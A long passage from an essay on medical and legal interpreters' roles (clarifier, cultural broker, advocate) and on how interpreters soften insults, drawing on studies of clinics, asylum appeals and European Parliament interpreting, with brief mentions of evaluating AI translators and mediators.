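Some interpreters would be glad to leave the explaining to clinicians. *Challenges of Joint Crisis Plans with Migrant Patients* reports on focus groups about plans that psychiatric patients and staff draw up together in case of a future crisis. The interpreters said they simplified and rephrased what people said, often adding examples, but several found it difficult to do this while translating accurately. One felt unable to translate a document and thought it was the doctor's job to explain what it meant.

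Interpreters also need explanations themselves, and asking can be unpleasant. In *Interpreters' experiences of participating in an introduction course in the healthcare sector*, a Danish study, some interpreters admitted that they guessed at medical terms and hid it because they feared complaints or losing their jobs. One who asked a doctor what a word meant felt humiliated when the doctor asked how long they had been an interpreter. Clarifying is the least controversial role beyond that of conduit, but it still depends on doctors accepting interruptions.

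### Explaining a custom

According to Bhalla and colleagues, cultural brokers usually make up for gaps in the health professional's knowledge, not the patient's. In advance care planning, for example, staff ask patients what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. In some cultures, people believe that talking about a death makes it more likely, so even an accurately translated question may sound as if the doctor wishes the patient harm. If the interpreter explains this beforehand, the doctor can look for another way to raise the subject.

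The label dates from at least 1984, when Kaufert and Koolage called the Cree and Saulteaux interpreters in their hospital study "culture brokers". *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation* cites the same work on the role conflicts that such interpreters experience.

Hordyk, Macdonald and Brassard (2017) describe these conflicts in *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec*, which draws on 14 weeks of visits to four Inuit communities and on interviews at a Montreal hospital. The 103 people they spoke to included 24 current and former interpreters. Many of the interpreters had no formal training, and their jobs could also include cleaning and washing patients. In the small communities, they often knew the patients personally.

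Doctors sometimes expected these interpreters to tell a family that someone was dying, although by local custom that task belongs to community leaders and elders with the experience to help people grieve. Doctors could also be very direct about how long a patient had left. Some interpreters translated the prognosis exactly, and this seemed more common in the hospitals, where they had fewer personal ties to patients. Several others told families that only God knew when a person would die. One learned to be careful early in her career, after she translated a doctor's prediction and people demanded to know why she had said it.

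The interpreters knew something the doctors didn't, and some patients later thanked one of them for being indirect. But a doctor who believes a patient has heard "a few months" may go on to discuss treatment with someone who hasn't heard that. The interpreters could have told the doctors what they knew instead of changing the message. Similarly, the staff guidelines that Hordyk and colleagues drew up from their interviews advise doctors to learn about patients' spiritual beliefs and to tell patients that even doctors cannot know the time of death, which is honest and ensures that doctor and patient have heard the same thing.

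Interpreters outside Nunavik face similar moral conflicts. The review *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations* found that every study it covered reported some form of the conflicts Hordyk and colleagues described.

In the German interviews, people mentioned features of the cultural broker's role more often than features of any other role. They mostly talked about adapting what they said to the patient, and much less about explaining the patient to the doctor. A Syrian physician who also mediates gave an example of explaining German practice. He said that in Syria the doctor decides, and patients from the Middle East can find it odd when a German doctor asks them to help choose a treatment. He tells them that he knows which method is good and is asking because he wants them to understand their treatment and share in the decision. Without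 this explanation, a patient could easily think the doctor was asking out of incompetence.

Doctors disagree about whether they want interpreters to act as cultural brokers. Schwei and colleagues interviewed five paediatricians and six family doctors in one Wisconsin health system about appointments with children. Earlier research they cite, including Leanza's 2005 study of how interpreters, physicians and researchers see the role in paediatrics, found that interpreters often do more than act as conduits, but all 11 doctors saw passing on language as the interpreter's main job. Some also wanted help with cultural nuance, while one thought it a tricky role that interpreters should take on only when communication was badly breaking down, a view close to the pyramid model. The few who welcomed cultural explanations insisted that these were very different from an interpreter's own opinions.

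A brief explanation from an interpreter can stop a doctor from pursuing the wrong issue. Most of the health workers in *A qualitative study exploring the use of interpreters in a healthcare setting*, which concerns young refugees and asylum seekers, remembered a remote interpreter offering a cultural insight or clarification. One had been trying to find out why a teenager wouldn't give a stool sample, and the interpreter explained that the difficulty was cultural instead of continuing to translate the questions.

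### Mediators on the hospital staff

Some European hospitals employ intercultural mediators, whose job includes explaining as well as translating, so they don't have to justify each explanation as an exception to the conduit role.

*A mixed method study design* describes two neighbouring hospitals in Brussels that set up a language assistance and intercultural mediation service to prevent discrimination. Half of the patients in their outpatient clinics for blood cancers were born abroad, and 40% have a mother tongue other than French or Dutch. The paper is a protocol for a study of whether patients take their cancer drugs as prescribed, so it shows why a hospital might want mediators but doesn't evaluate their work.

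*The Intercultural Mediator as a Bridge in Healthcare Professional–Migrant Patient Care Relationships* is based on 2024 interviews with nine nurses and four physicians who worked with mediators at two public hospitals in Italy. They thought that mediators improved communication and trust and helped them give culturally sensitive care. They complained mainly about organisation, because mediators weren't always available and weren't properly part of the teams.

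Nurses and doctors can judge well whether a mediator makes their work easier, but they are much less able to judge whether the mediator's explanations are right, because they need a mediator when they don't know the patient's language or customs. They could be just as satisfied with a confident but mistaken explanation as with a correct one.

A mediator who sees the same patients repeatedly can talk about them as individuals instead of talking about their culture. *Inter-professional collaboration reduces the burden of caring for patients with mental illnesses* looks at a primary care project that involved a Turkish and a Bulgarian mediator. A social worker there said that the mediators knew some patients very well, could explain their background and were often confidential advisers to them. This knowledge is useful, but patients who confide in a mediator may not expect the mediator to share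 what they said with the staff, and the mediator has to decide what to pass on.

### When the broker is wrong

Interpreters may not know a patient's culture well. *Psychological risks experienced by interpreters in the domestic violence cases* points out that people who share a language don't necessarily share a culture, though others in the room may assume they do. A doctor in the German study made a similar point about Arabic, which has many dialects and some words that only people from a particular culture understand. An interpreter from Damascus might therefore know little about family life in a Sudanese village, even though a German doctor would see both the interpreter and a patient from that village as Arabic speakers.

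Interpreters can also mistake their own views for their culture's. A medical interpreter quoted by Bhalla and colleagues described another interpreter who had twice told a patient's wife to listen to her husband, saying that a good Hispanic, Christian woman obeys him. That interpreter presumably saw this as a cultural norm, but plenty of Hispanic Christian women would disagree, perhaps including the wife. In practice, the interpreter was taking the husband's side.

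Even an accurate generalisation can mislead a doctor about a particular family. One of the Wisconsin doctors imagined a colleague getting frustrated with a Hmong family who weren't giving their child medicine. She would like the interpreter to speak to the doctor outside the examination room and explain that Hmong families are sometimes reluctant to give medicine because of a particular belief. She said the explanation needn't be about that family, but the doctor will apply it to them because they are the reason for the conversation. The family may have stopped the medicine because it made the child sick or because they couldn't afford any more, and they can't correct the interpreter because they aren't in the conversation.

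An apparent cultural difference is sometimes a difference in medical knowledge. *Communication about distress and well-being* draws on Raymond's 2014 distinction between cultural brokering, which bridges different beliefs and practices, and epistemic brokering, which bridges the gap between what professionals and patients know. A doctor in the German study found that a list of a treatment's risks could frighten migrant patients because they thought everything on it would happen to them. A German patient who had never had an operation might be just as frightened. If an interpreter attributes the fear to culture, the doctor may conclude that the patient is unusual and not realize that the risks were badly explained.

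An interpreter who feels sure they know what a patient thinks may stop asking. In *TCM practitioners' perspectives on AI-assisted ad hoc interpreting in China*, practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine described untrained interpreters answering questions meant for patients without passing them on. Trained interpreters should know not to do this, but a cultural broker who tells the doctor that "people from there would never agree to that" has also answered for the patient without passing on the question.

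Shared culture can be an obstacle. A health worker in the study of young asylum seekers wondered how interpreters feel when they have to talk about sex with someone from their own country, and whether shame changes what they say. An interpreter from elsewhere might know less about the taboo and be less affected by it.

### Letting the parties ask each other

These objections apply to interpreters who explain a patient's culture. An interpreter can instead point out that there may be a misunderstanding and let the parties find out what it is.

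In the case of the Hmong family, the interpreter could tell the doctor, "Hmong people don't like giving medicine," or say more cautiously that some Hmong families have worries about it. Or they could say in front of the parents, in both languages, "The interpreter wonders whether the parents have concerns about this medicine. Would you like to ask them?" This last version lets the parents speak for themselves, so nobody has to decide what Hmong people believe. If the interpreter is wrong, correcting the mistake takes perhaps half a minute. The parents say that they have no objection but the child keeps vomiting the medicine up, and the doctor prescribes something else.

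The drawback is that a doctor who knows nothing about the belief may ask a poor question, and the parents may be too polite to answer it frankly. One of the German mediators said that people from Middle Eastern cultures rarely say "no" because they consider it impolite. The interpreter may therefore need to be more specific and suggest, for instance, that the doctor ask what would make it difficult to give the medicine at home. The parents can't answer that question with a polite yes, and it uses the interpreter's knowledge without attributing any belief to them.

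Interpreters can give general background more easily before the appointment. Bhalla and colleagues describe a team that began holding a quick "pre-huddle", in which staff told the interpreter about the patient's condition and the treatment's aim, and asked about likely problems of language and culture. The patient isn't there to disagree, so staff still need to ask the patient whether what they learned is right. But they have time to think about how to ask, which they wouldn't have during a quarrel.

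Researchers have started to test whether AI systems can make this sort of open intervention. *CC-Mediation* (2026) evaluates language models as mediators between people from different cultures. In response to one prompt, the model must write a single remark of up to four sentences, addressed to both participants. Another model then scores how well the remark matches a written definition of what the mediator should do, so a remark could score highly without helping the two people understand each other.

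### The father's insult again

The father has just told the paediatrician, "You are an idiot, and you are not touching my son again." Under the graded model, the interpreter begins as a conduit and renders all of it, for the reasons in the previous section. The interpreter may then see a need for clarification. For example, if it is unclear whether the father is refusing any further examination or only one by this doctor, the interpreter can say so and let the doctor ask him.

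Suppose also that, just before the outburst, the doctor had asked the father which of two treatments he would prefer. The interpreter suspects that the father took the question as the Syrian physician described, as an admission that the doctor didn't know what to do. After translating the insult, the interpreter could add, "This is the interpreter speaking. He may have understood your question about the treatments to mean that you weren't sure. You could ask him." The interpreter could then tell the father the same thing in his own language.

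The father might agree that this was what had upset him. Or he might say, "No, I'm angry because you gave him twice the right dose last week." In that case, the interpreter's guess was wrong but did no harm, and the doctor has learned about a possible overdose.

Suppose the interpreter had used the same guess to replace the insult: "He is uneasy, because where he comes from the doctor decides." The paediatrician would probably respond with a friendly explanation of how German or American doctors involve parents in decisions. The father would hear this just after calling the doctor an idiot over a wrong dose and forbidding any further contact with his son. The doctor wouldn't know about the insult or the refusal, and would have no reason to doubt the interpreter's guess.

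The interpreter has the same cultural knowledge and wish to help in both versions, but only the open explanation lets the doctor weigh the theory against what the father said.

A cultural explanation can be bad even when both parties know it comes from the interpreter. For example, an interpreter might render a father's insult and then add that people in his country shout at doctors all the time and mean nothing by it. The father may have meant the insult, and this explanation encourages the doctor to ignore him.

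Developers who instruct AI translators face the same choice between explaining and replacing. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) includes instructions for a translation model to do both. The model should translate liberally and adjust for cultural norms or sensitivities where appropriate, but put any additional clarification in brackets, in the reader's language. The brackets show the reader that the note isn't part of the message, whereas an adjustment to the message itself looks like the other person's own words. However, the person who wrote the original may not be able to read the note.

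*Bridging the Usability Gap* recommends that designers give machine interpreters explicit policies for choosing between a literal rendering, an equivalent expression and an open explanation. For insults, designers would have to decide whether "cultural sensitivity" ever justifies leaving one out.

An interpreter can also give the speaker a chance to change the words. Bhalla and colleagues retell how a medical resident met an elderly man with severe scoliosis and exclaimed, beaming, that it was the worst case he had ever seen. The interpreter introduced herself, remarked that the resident had seemed very excited, and asked how he would like her to interpret that. Taken aback, the resident asked her to tell the patient that he was very happy to meet him, and she did.

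This is better than if the interpreter had softened the remark herself, because the resident chose the new words and knew what the patient would hear. But she was open only with the resident. The patient had noticed the excitement and seemed unsure what to make of it, and the new sentence didn't explain it to him.

The father could have the same opportunity. The interpreter might ask him, "Do you want me to say it exactly like that?" and tell the doctor about the question. The father might drop "idiot" and keep the refusal, or he might say yes. But if the interpreter asks only after rude remarks, a father who depends on the interpreter for everything else he needs to say that morning may well take the question as a request to be polite.

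## The interpreter as advocate

An interpreter who asks a father whether he really wants the doctor to hear "idiot" leaves the decision to him. An advocate acts on one party's behalf, usually the patient's, and may do so without being asked. Bhalla and colleagues exclude from advocacy the relaying of wishes a patient has already expressed. Under their definition, an interpreter who puts a patient's "I'd like a second opinion" into English is only a conduit, while one who thinks the patient needs a second opinion and acts on that before the patient has mentioned it is an advocate.

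Advocates therefore have to judge what somebody else needs. The damage from a wrong judgement depends on what the interpreter does next, and people use "advocacy" for at least three quite different activities.

### Speaking up, practical help and reshaping

An interpreter acts as an advocate by warning someone about a serious mistake. *It's the difference between life and death* collects professional medical interpreters' views on patient safety. One interpreter said they would feel bound to speak up if nurses were preparing a client for heart surgery when she needed surgery on her finger.

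Some interpreters give practical help by getting people services. A mediator interviewed for *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany* said that patients often ask him to recommend someone, and that he tries to put them in touch with people they wouldn't otherwise reach. *Mental Health and Work Experiences of Interpreters in the Mental Health Care*, a review of research on interpreters who work with refugees, mentions interpreters who help clients deal with the authorities.

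Reshaping means changing a party's words to improve that party's chance of success. An interpreter at an asylum hearing might tidy up a rambling answer because a judge will find a tidy one easier to believe. The interpreter who turns the father's insult into a polite request might likewise be trying to make the listener more receptive to him.

An interpreter can speak up or give practical help and still render every sentence faithfully. Someone who believes in strict accuracy can therefore still want an interpreter to shout if a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong organ. The surgeon hears the warning as the interpreter's own and can check it or ignore it. But when an interpreter reshapes an applicant's words while rendering them for a judge, the judge attributes the changes to the applicant, who doesn't know there is anything to correct.

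### What the codes allow

NCIHC's 2005 standards let interpreters speak out to protect someone from serious harm, for instance when staff have overlooked a life-threatening allergy. Interpreters may also act against mistreatment, for example by telling a supervisor about a pattern of disrespect towards patients. The standards don't require interpreters to do either, and those who do must still follow the strict accuracy rules.

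California's standards, as Bhalla and colleagues quote them, are broader. Advocates "actively support change in the interest of patient health and wellbeing", which could cover much of a social worker's job.

Australia's national code for interpreters requires confidentiality, impartiality and accuracy, according to *Overcoming language barriers in community-based research with refugee and migrant populations*, and discourages advocacy, according to Ozolins. Interpreters in Britain also tend to keep to a narrow role. *Invisible labour*, a study of interpreters in maternity care, reports that the conduit model is influential in Britain. An interpreter who took part in *They think we're OK and we know we're not*, a British study of asylum seekers' health care, said that people expect an advocate, but interpreters learn to interpret literally and can't be one. He wanted this explained to patients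 more clearly.

These codes probably differ less over emergencies than over other situations. A hospital cleaner who noticed that the nurses had the wrong operation in mind would say so, and an Australian disciplinary panel seems unlikely to punish an interpreter for doing the same. The codes disagree about patients who are in no immediate danger but are being treated unfairly. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of an interpreter who sees staff deny patients information, care or benefits they are entitled to, and who could lose their job by objecting. An American interpreter could cite the national standards in defence, but some employers treat any departure from the conduit role as grounds for dismissal.

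Uncertainty about the role can itself cause problems. Among the American interpreters in *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations*, 51% of those who felt clear about their role thought that discussions went well, compared with 11% of the others. They were rating their own conversations, and a well-run hospital might produce both clear roles and good conversations, so we can't infer from the gap which role is best.

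### When the doctor is about to make a mistake

A Syrian mother brought her son's vaccination card to a German paediatrician, who couldn't read the Arabic and decided to repeat all the boy's vaccinations. The mediator, who had a medical background, thought this was wrong and told the mother what the doctor was planning. The mother asked why, since her son had already had all of them. The mediator translated the question and added her own, asking whether the doctor could check the boy's antibodies first. She described this as stepping out of her role as a mediator and into her role as a medical professional.

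The mediator acted well in several respects. The mother had a chance to object for herself, and the mediator put her own view to the paediatrician as a question, which he could easily have answered if she had been wrong. But she may have been too sure that repeating the vaccinations was bodily harm, since doctors generally consider extra doses of most childhood vaccines safe. The paediatrician's problem was that he couldn't read Arabic, so she could have solved much of it by translating the card, which any conduit could do.

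People in the German interviews mentioned advocacy less than any other role. Only the mediators described it, not any of the 15 physicians who also interpret. A physician who corrects a colleague while interpreting may think of the correction as practising medicine.

Most interpreters know less medicine than this mediator did, but they may know the patient. The interpreter who imagined the wrong operation expected to recognise the mistake from having worked with the client before. But Bhalla and colleagues found that even telling a clinician about previous work with a patient may breach confidentiality. A breach that prevents the wrong operation seems easy to justify, but it is less clear what an interpreter should do if a patient tells one clinic about a drug problem and doesn't mention it at the next.

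When there is time, the interpreter can ask the patient for permission before speaking up. Bhalla and colleagues retell the story of an interpreter who was walking with a patient between appointments when the patient mentioned that her husband hit her. The interpreter thought the clinicians needed to know but couldn't tell them without the patient's permission. The patient eventually gave it and got additional help as a result. Later that day the husband came to the clinic, ran into the interpreter and asked where his wife was. The interpreter claimed not to know her.

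This interpreter took the patient's side and even lied for her, but didn't decide for her what the clinicians should hear. The interpreter learned about the violence only because the two were talking without a health professional present, which some practitioners think interpreters should never do.

### Friend or interpreter?

Some practitioners argue that chatting with a patient in the waiting room about why they have come compromises an interpreter's impartiality. Others think it helps the interpreter do a better job. Neither side disputes that patients can become attached to interpreters, often before they trust anyone else in the room.

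Mental health interpreters interviewed for *(Mis)recognition in the Therapeutic Alliance* said that refugees in Britain tended to trust them first and the clinician later. One said that clients trust the doctor but "trust me more that I am speaking on their behalf". An interpreter speaks on a client's behalf by voicing what the client says, but the client may take the phrase to mean arguing their case.

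An interpreter quoted in *Challenges of Joint Crisis Plans with Migrant Patients* said that interpreters must be neutral and impartial, but also "a bit on the migrants' side". In this interpreter's experience, patients confide more in someone who is a little more than an interpreter. This helps the psychiatrist, who can't do much for a patient who won't talk. But a patient who feels he is among friends may mention that he has stopped taking his tablets. The interpreter has to translate that too, and the patient may feel betrayed.

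Practical help can also turn into advice. Telling a refugee where the housing office is requires only local knowledge, but the review of interpreters in refugee mental health care also found a case in which an interpreter advocated that a client leave the practitioner. The practitioner may have been bad, but an interpreter is poorly placed to judge whether a therapy is failing or merely at a painful stage. Some interpreters liked this wider, more active role, some found it a burden, and some preferred to be conduits because it felt safe.

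Hospitals don't always enforce the limits of the interpreter's role when extra work would help them. According to Bhalla and colleagues, staff sometimes ask interpreters to give patients all their discharge instructions or to phone them with appointment reminders. This is the clinic's work, but if the interpreter refuses, the patient may go without instructions.

### The argument from unequal power

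The general argument for advocacy starts from the parties' unequal power, which a faithful rendition does not change. The argument is that the interpreter should help the weaker person, because often only the interpreter understands both people well enough to see where that person is going wrong.

The first part of the argument for advocacy is well supported in medicine. According to *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada*, patients who face language barriers and have a precarious immigration status are often disempowered, which makes them less likely to bring a malpractice claim. Such patients sometimes undergo procedures they didn't want because nobody obtained proper consent. Many of these harms come from having no interpreter, and a good conduit would prevent some of them. The argument for advocacy therefore depends on harms that remain even when everyone understands the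 words.

Asylum hearings offer better examples. In *Interpreters in UK Asylum Appeals*, Richardson (2025) explains that applicants must prove a well-founded fear of persecution mainly by talking. Officials and judges compare what an applicant says at a first screening, a long interview and an appeal, and inconsistencies damage their credibility. The Home Office refused 52% of applicants at the initial decision in 2024. About 15% of those who appeal have no legal representative.

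Richardson analysed published reports of UK appeals from 2000 to 2024, reading 30 recent ones closely, and concluded that interpreters materially affected outcomes. In some cases a problem with the interpreting was the main reason for the appeal. Richardson cites earlier researchers who found that some interpreters act as advocates, helping asylum seekers through a confusing legal process to reduce their disadvantage. Cultural differences can make a true story sound false to an official, and the interpreter may be the only person present who notices.

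Sign language interpreters see a similar inequality between deaf patients and hearing doctors. *Key components in the professional ethics of sign language interpreters*, a study from Colombia, describes interpreters who feel compelled to remain advocates but must not express opinions or feelings during an appointment, even when they see someone treat a deaf patient unjustly. One interpreter said he had to hold back tears while interpreting bad news.

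In Roy's account of the history of sign language interpreting, the early helpers were also on deaf people's side, but they still patronised them. A better ally would help a deaf patient get what she has decided to ask for. If she wants to challenge the doctor, the ally makes sure that the doctor stops and watches her sign, but the ally also lets the matter drop if she prefers, however unjust it seems.

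### Which side does the interpreter take?

Unequal power gives someone a reason to help the weaker party, but some interpreters act as advocates for the stronger one. Richardson cites research by Díez, who observed an interpreter at a Spanish asylum hearing adding their own questions and leaving out information. The interpreter in effect became a second interviewer, helping the state assess whether the applicant was credible.

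Interpreters can also favour the institution without meaning to. Richardson reports that when judges are impatient, some interpreters translate only the questions put directly to the appellant. This speeds up the hearing, but the appellant misses much of what is said.

Something similar happens in German clinics. One mediator said he skips remarks he thinks are irrelevant, because otherwise the conversation will drag on. Another sometimes conveys a little less when patients describe their feelings, since they can talk "endlessly". These mediators have become gatekeepers, who decide which of a patient's remarks reach the doctor. A tired doctor may be grateful, but a passing remark about feeling dizzy on the stairs may be the one fact that should change the prescription, and a mediator without medical training can't know that. Nobody asked these mediators to work for the clinic against the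 patient, and they were only trying to save time, which the clinic is always short of.

Interpreters also have prejudices. In *'Your heart is resting and pumping at the same time'*, gay and other sexual minority men describe seeking asylum. Some had respectful interpreters, while others had interpreters who looked shocked or judgmental when they mentioned their sexual orientation. As a result, some of these men left out important information that their claims could depend on. *Remote Interpreting in Immigration Tribunals* lists doubts about whether a claim is genuine among the biases that can affect an interpreter's work. An interpreter with such doubts would make a poor advocate, and the applicant usually can't find out about them in advance.

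Sometimes it is hard to say whom an intervention serves. *When Distress Goes Unseen* summarises Hsieh's finding that health professionals and interpreters may both try to manage a consultation, so good communication depends on coordinating their aims. Hsieh was also the interpreter who asked the medical resident how to convey his delight at the scoliosis. She spared the patient an insensitive remark and the resident the embarrassment of having the patient understand it.

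### Getting the person's interests wrong

An interpreter who sincerely takes the weaker party's side can still harm them. Bhalla and colleagues quote an account of a doctor telling a pregnant girl that she needed amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. The interpreter told her it wasn't a good test, she didn't need it and she should forget it. The interpreter may have known someone who miscarried after the test or objected to what people do with the results. Either way, the girl lost the chance to weigh the doctor's reasons, and the doctor presumably thought the girl had heard them.

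Relatives make it harder to know what a patient wants. A mediator in Germany described a Muslim woman who refused to let a male doctor examine her. The mediator tried to negotiate the best outcome for the patient and said that the woman would have been mortified. Yet she also said that the woman didn't want a male doctor, "or her husband didn't want it". The mediator was defending the woman's dignity if the wish was her own, but may have been helping the husband to delay his wife's treatment if it was only his. Somebody needed to ask the woman, preferably without her husband present.

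Reshaping an applicant's words can make his accounts contradict each other, a problem peculiar to asylum cases. Suppose his language has one word for both brothers and male cousins, and he uses it for a man soldiers arrested. The first interpreter knows the family and says "cousin" to avoid confusion. At the appeal, a different interpreter says "brother", which is an equally good translation. The judge now has two accounts that differ on who was arrested.

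This case is invented, but Richardson explains why it could easily happen. An applicant will probably have a different interpreter at each stage, and even two excellent interpreters may translate the same words differently. The transcripts contain only the English, so the judge sees no sign that an interpreter chose the word and may conclude that the applicant is lying. The more an interpreter improves an account, the more likely it is that a later, more literal translation will contradict it. The first interpreter could instead have told both the official and the applicant that the word has two meanings, and suggested asking the applicant which he meant. The transcript would then have recorded the answer as the applicant's own.

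Advocacy also takes more skill than many interpreters have had a chance to acquire. For asylum appeals in England and Wales, an interpreter in one of the 46 "standard" languages needs a degree-level diploma or its equivalent and 100 hours of experience. Richardson found that an interpreter in one of the 152 languages classed as rare needs only 50 hours of experience and no qualification. Those languages include Tigrinya, Amharic and Oromo, which many asylum seekers speak. The applicants who might gain most from a skilled advocate are therefore among the most likely to get an interpreter with little training.

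### How advocates can reply

Supporters of the advocate model can point out that most of these interpreters were supposed to be neutral. The Spanish interpreter who joined in the questioning wasn't following a theory of advocacy, and neither were the mediators who skipped remarks to save time. If interpreters influence the outcome anyway, an official policy of neutrality may only hide that influence, which will tend to favour the institution. With an open duty to the weaker party, interpreters would at least know whom to favour, and patients would have grounds for complaint when interpreters favoured the other side.

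This argument has considerable merit, but those interpreters were also breaking the rule of accuracy, so their conduct is as much a reason to enforce that rule as to replace it. An open duty to help the applicant would also give the judge a reason to distrust every sentence the interpreter says, including the true ones. Asylum claims depend so heavily on the applicant being believed that honest applicants could end up worse off.

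Advocates can also say that silence does harm. If the mediator had kept quiet, the boy would have had a course of injections he may not have needed. If the interpreter had treated the patient's remark about her husband as outside an interpreter's job, the patient might have gone home without help. Critics of advocacy tend to count the mistakes interpreters make when they intervene, but they should also count the mistakes that go uncorrected when nobody intervenes.

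The obvious way to avoid misjudging people's interests is to ask them. The interpreter who learned about the violence did this, and the mediator who knew about the vaccinations told the mother before saying anything to the doctor. Both cases involved speaking up or giving practical help, and consent for these is fairly easy to get. Another mediator in the German interviews comforts patients after bad news and always tells the doctor what she has said. She says the doctors usually don't mind.

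Telling people about a change does not always justify it. The palliative care review found Australian health professionals divided over whether interpreters may use some "artistic licence" if they inform the clinician. A clinician who knows about a change can at least ask for the original, but the patient also needs to know. Even consent may not be enough. An asylum seeker might gratefully agree to let an interpreter leave out a confusing detail, but his claim may legally depend on that detail. The interpreter would be giving legal advice without knowing the law, and the judge would still hear the result as the applicant's own testimony.

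A lawyer can give that advice openly as the applicant's representative and leave the interpreter to translate. Hospitals can employ someone else to take up patients' complaints. Dividing the roles this way answers much of the argument from unequal power, but only when such a person is available. For the roughly 15% of appellants without a representative, the interpreter may be the only person at the hearing who both speaks their language and knows how a hearing works.

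## How human interpreters soften hostile speech

Interpreters change what people say even when they aren't taking sides. In February 2010 Nigel Farage, a British member of the European Parliament, told Herman Van Rompuy, the new president of the European Council, that he had the charisma of "a damp rag" and looked like a junior bank clerk. The interpreters had a second or two to find an equivalent in their own languages. Researchers have since studied hours of such speeches to see how much of an insult interpreters convey to listeners.

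### What an insult attacks

Most studies of softening start from the idea of face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Goffman described it in the 1960s, and in 1987 the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided it into positive and negative face. As Wang (2025) explains in *The Speaker Is Being Impolite. How Is the Interpreter Interpreting That?*, positive face is the wish to be liked, understood or admired, and negative face is the wish to act without interference from others.

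A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes. In *Norms in Face-Threatening Instances of Simultaneous Conference Interpreting*, Lenglet (2015) gives examples from Brown and Levinson's list. Insults and criticism threaten the listener's positive face, while orders and requests threaten their negative face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for instance by apologising.

Brown and Levinson thought that people generally try to soften acts that threaten someone's face, or public self-image, and that how they do so depends on how serious the threat is. Most of us would ask a colleague for a pen directly, but would apologise or hint before asking for a loan. An interpreter who softens an insult applies the same habit to someone else's words.

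The father in the hospital clinic commits two face-threatening acts in one sentence. "You are an idiot" attacks the paediatrician's positive face, and "You are not touching my son again" attacks her negative face because it forbids her to do something. An interpreter who is sensitive to politeness will hear both as harsh and may soften both, even though the second refuses consent.

Critics doubt that face works the same way everywhere. Xiang, Zheng and Feng cite Japanese and Chinese scholars who think negative face reflects Western individualism in *Interpreting impoliteness and over-politeness*. A Chinese host who presses a gift on a guest several times is being courteous, but a British guest may find this pushy.

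What counts as rude also varies between languages, so an interpreter who changes the wording isn't always softening it. One British speaker in the European Parliament referred to its president, Jerzy Buzek, as "Mr Buzek", and the Polish interpreter said "President Buzek". Polish courtesy requires the title for someone of that rank, so a literal translation would have been ruder than the English.

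Interpreters can also create rudeness by accident. In *Interpreting Impoliteness*, Felberg and Šarić (2017) repeat a courtroom example from Mason and Stewart. A Spanish-speaking witness mentioned arriving in 1969 and, in a neutral tone, asked the listener to work out how many years ago that was. The interpreter translated this as "YOU figure it out," and people in the courtroom laughed.

### Six ways to soften a remark

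Many of the clearest examples come from Magdalena Bartłomiejczyk, who compared speeches by Farage and two colleagues from the UK Independence Party (UKIP) with their Polish interpretations. She describes the work in *Parliamentary impoliteness and the interpreter's gender* and, more briefly, in an article for Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists. She translated the Polish examples below back into English.

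The simplest method is omission. When a speaker referred to "your henchman Olli Rehn", the interpreter kept the reference to Rehn but dropped "henchman". Another remark, "You can smile, Mr Schulz, but you know nothing of financial markets", was left out entirely.

An interpreter can also choose milder words. When a speaker wanted Schulz "sacked", the interpreter said in Polish only that he would lose his job. In a role-play that Xiang and colleagues ran, a Chinese businessman called his British counterpart cunning, and one softened version turned this into a compliment, "a smart businessman".

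Interpreters can soften hostile speech with hedges, which make a claim weaker or less certain. When one speaker told an opponent that even his own supporters didn't believe him, the interpreter said in Polish that they "did not particularly believe" him. In Wang's study, Farage said that virtually nobody in the chamber had ever done a proper job, and one interpreter said that some of them may not have.

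Changing a pronoun can direct an attack away from its target. In interpretation, "You must have me escorted out, sir!" became "one will have to escort me out". When a speaker told his opponents that he wanted them all fired, the interpreter used "we all" for the people who would lose their jobs, which extended the threat to the speaker himself.

Interpreters can switch to reported speech, adding "he says" or "he insists that". This distances the interpreter from the remark but needn't weaken it. Some interpreters go further and describe the remark instead of rendering it. One Norwegian interpreter in Felberg and Šarić's survey often says, "he directs bad words towards you," and the listener then says there is no need to translate them.

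Finally, the interpreter can use a calmer voice. Another Norwegian interpreter speaks more loudly when a speaker shouts, "but not as high as the one talking". When Farage shouted at the chamber to listen, one of Wang's interpreters copied the shout and the gesture, but half of the 18 toned it down. Researchers who work only from transcripts will miss this softening.

Interpreters often combine several of these methods. A UKIP speaker predicted that a new EU regulator would consist of "ignorant bureaucrats, Scandinavian housewives, Bulgarian mafia and Romanian peg-makers". The Polish interpreter said "halfwits, housewives and I don't know who else", and also changed a sarcastic "you" to "they". "Halfwits" is hardly kinder than "ignorant bureaucrats", but the interpreter left out the insults to whole nations, and Bartłomiejczyk thinks this was deliberate.

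### How often interpreters soften attacks

Bartłomiejczyk collected every speech the three UKIP members gave in full sessions between September 2008 and the end of 2012 that the Parliament had put online. There were 218, lasting a little over five hours in total. She looked for what the linguist Jonathan Culpeper calls "impoliteness events", which usually contain several face-threatening acts and have a specific target. Because members of parliament routinely criticise each other, she counted only attacks that went further, for instance by insulting someone's intelligence or rejecting everything an opponent did. When in doubt, she often checked whether people in the chamber had heckled, laughed or applauded.

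She found 293 attacks, about one every 64 seconds, and judged whether each had the same effect in Polish. The interpreters preserved the force of 67, weakened 183, removed 30 and strengthened 13. They therefore softened nearly three-quarters of the attacks, usually by weakening them rather than removing them. Of the 126 speeches that contained an attack, 111 were milder overall in Polish.

In 2016 Cédric Magnifico and Bart Defrancq published a study of French speeches in the same Parliament and their English and Dutch interpretations. They counted 92 individual face-threatening acts. According to Wang, they concluded that interpreters had kept the force of most of them and toned down about a quarter.

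Wang had 18 freelance conference interpreters render Farage's first speech to the Parliament after the Brexit referendum from English into Chinese, as if for a group of visiting Chinese officials. The speech lasts about six minutes and contains 18 attacks, which gave Wang 324 renditions to classify.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Kept the force | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartłomiejczyk | 293 attacks, English to Polish | 23% | 62% |
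| Magnifico and Defrancq | 92 face-threatening acts, French to English and Dutch | 62% | 25% |
| Wang | 324 renditions of 18 attacks, English to Chinese | 20% | 61% |

The Polish and Chinese results are very similar, although the languages are very different. The second study's results probably differ partly because its material was milder. Bartłomiejczyk doubts that even the blunter remarks in it would count as impolite by parliamentary standards. Interpreters may pass on ordinary criticism and soften only serious insults.

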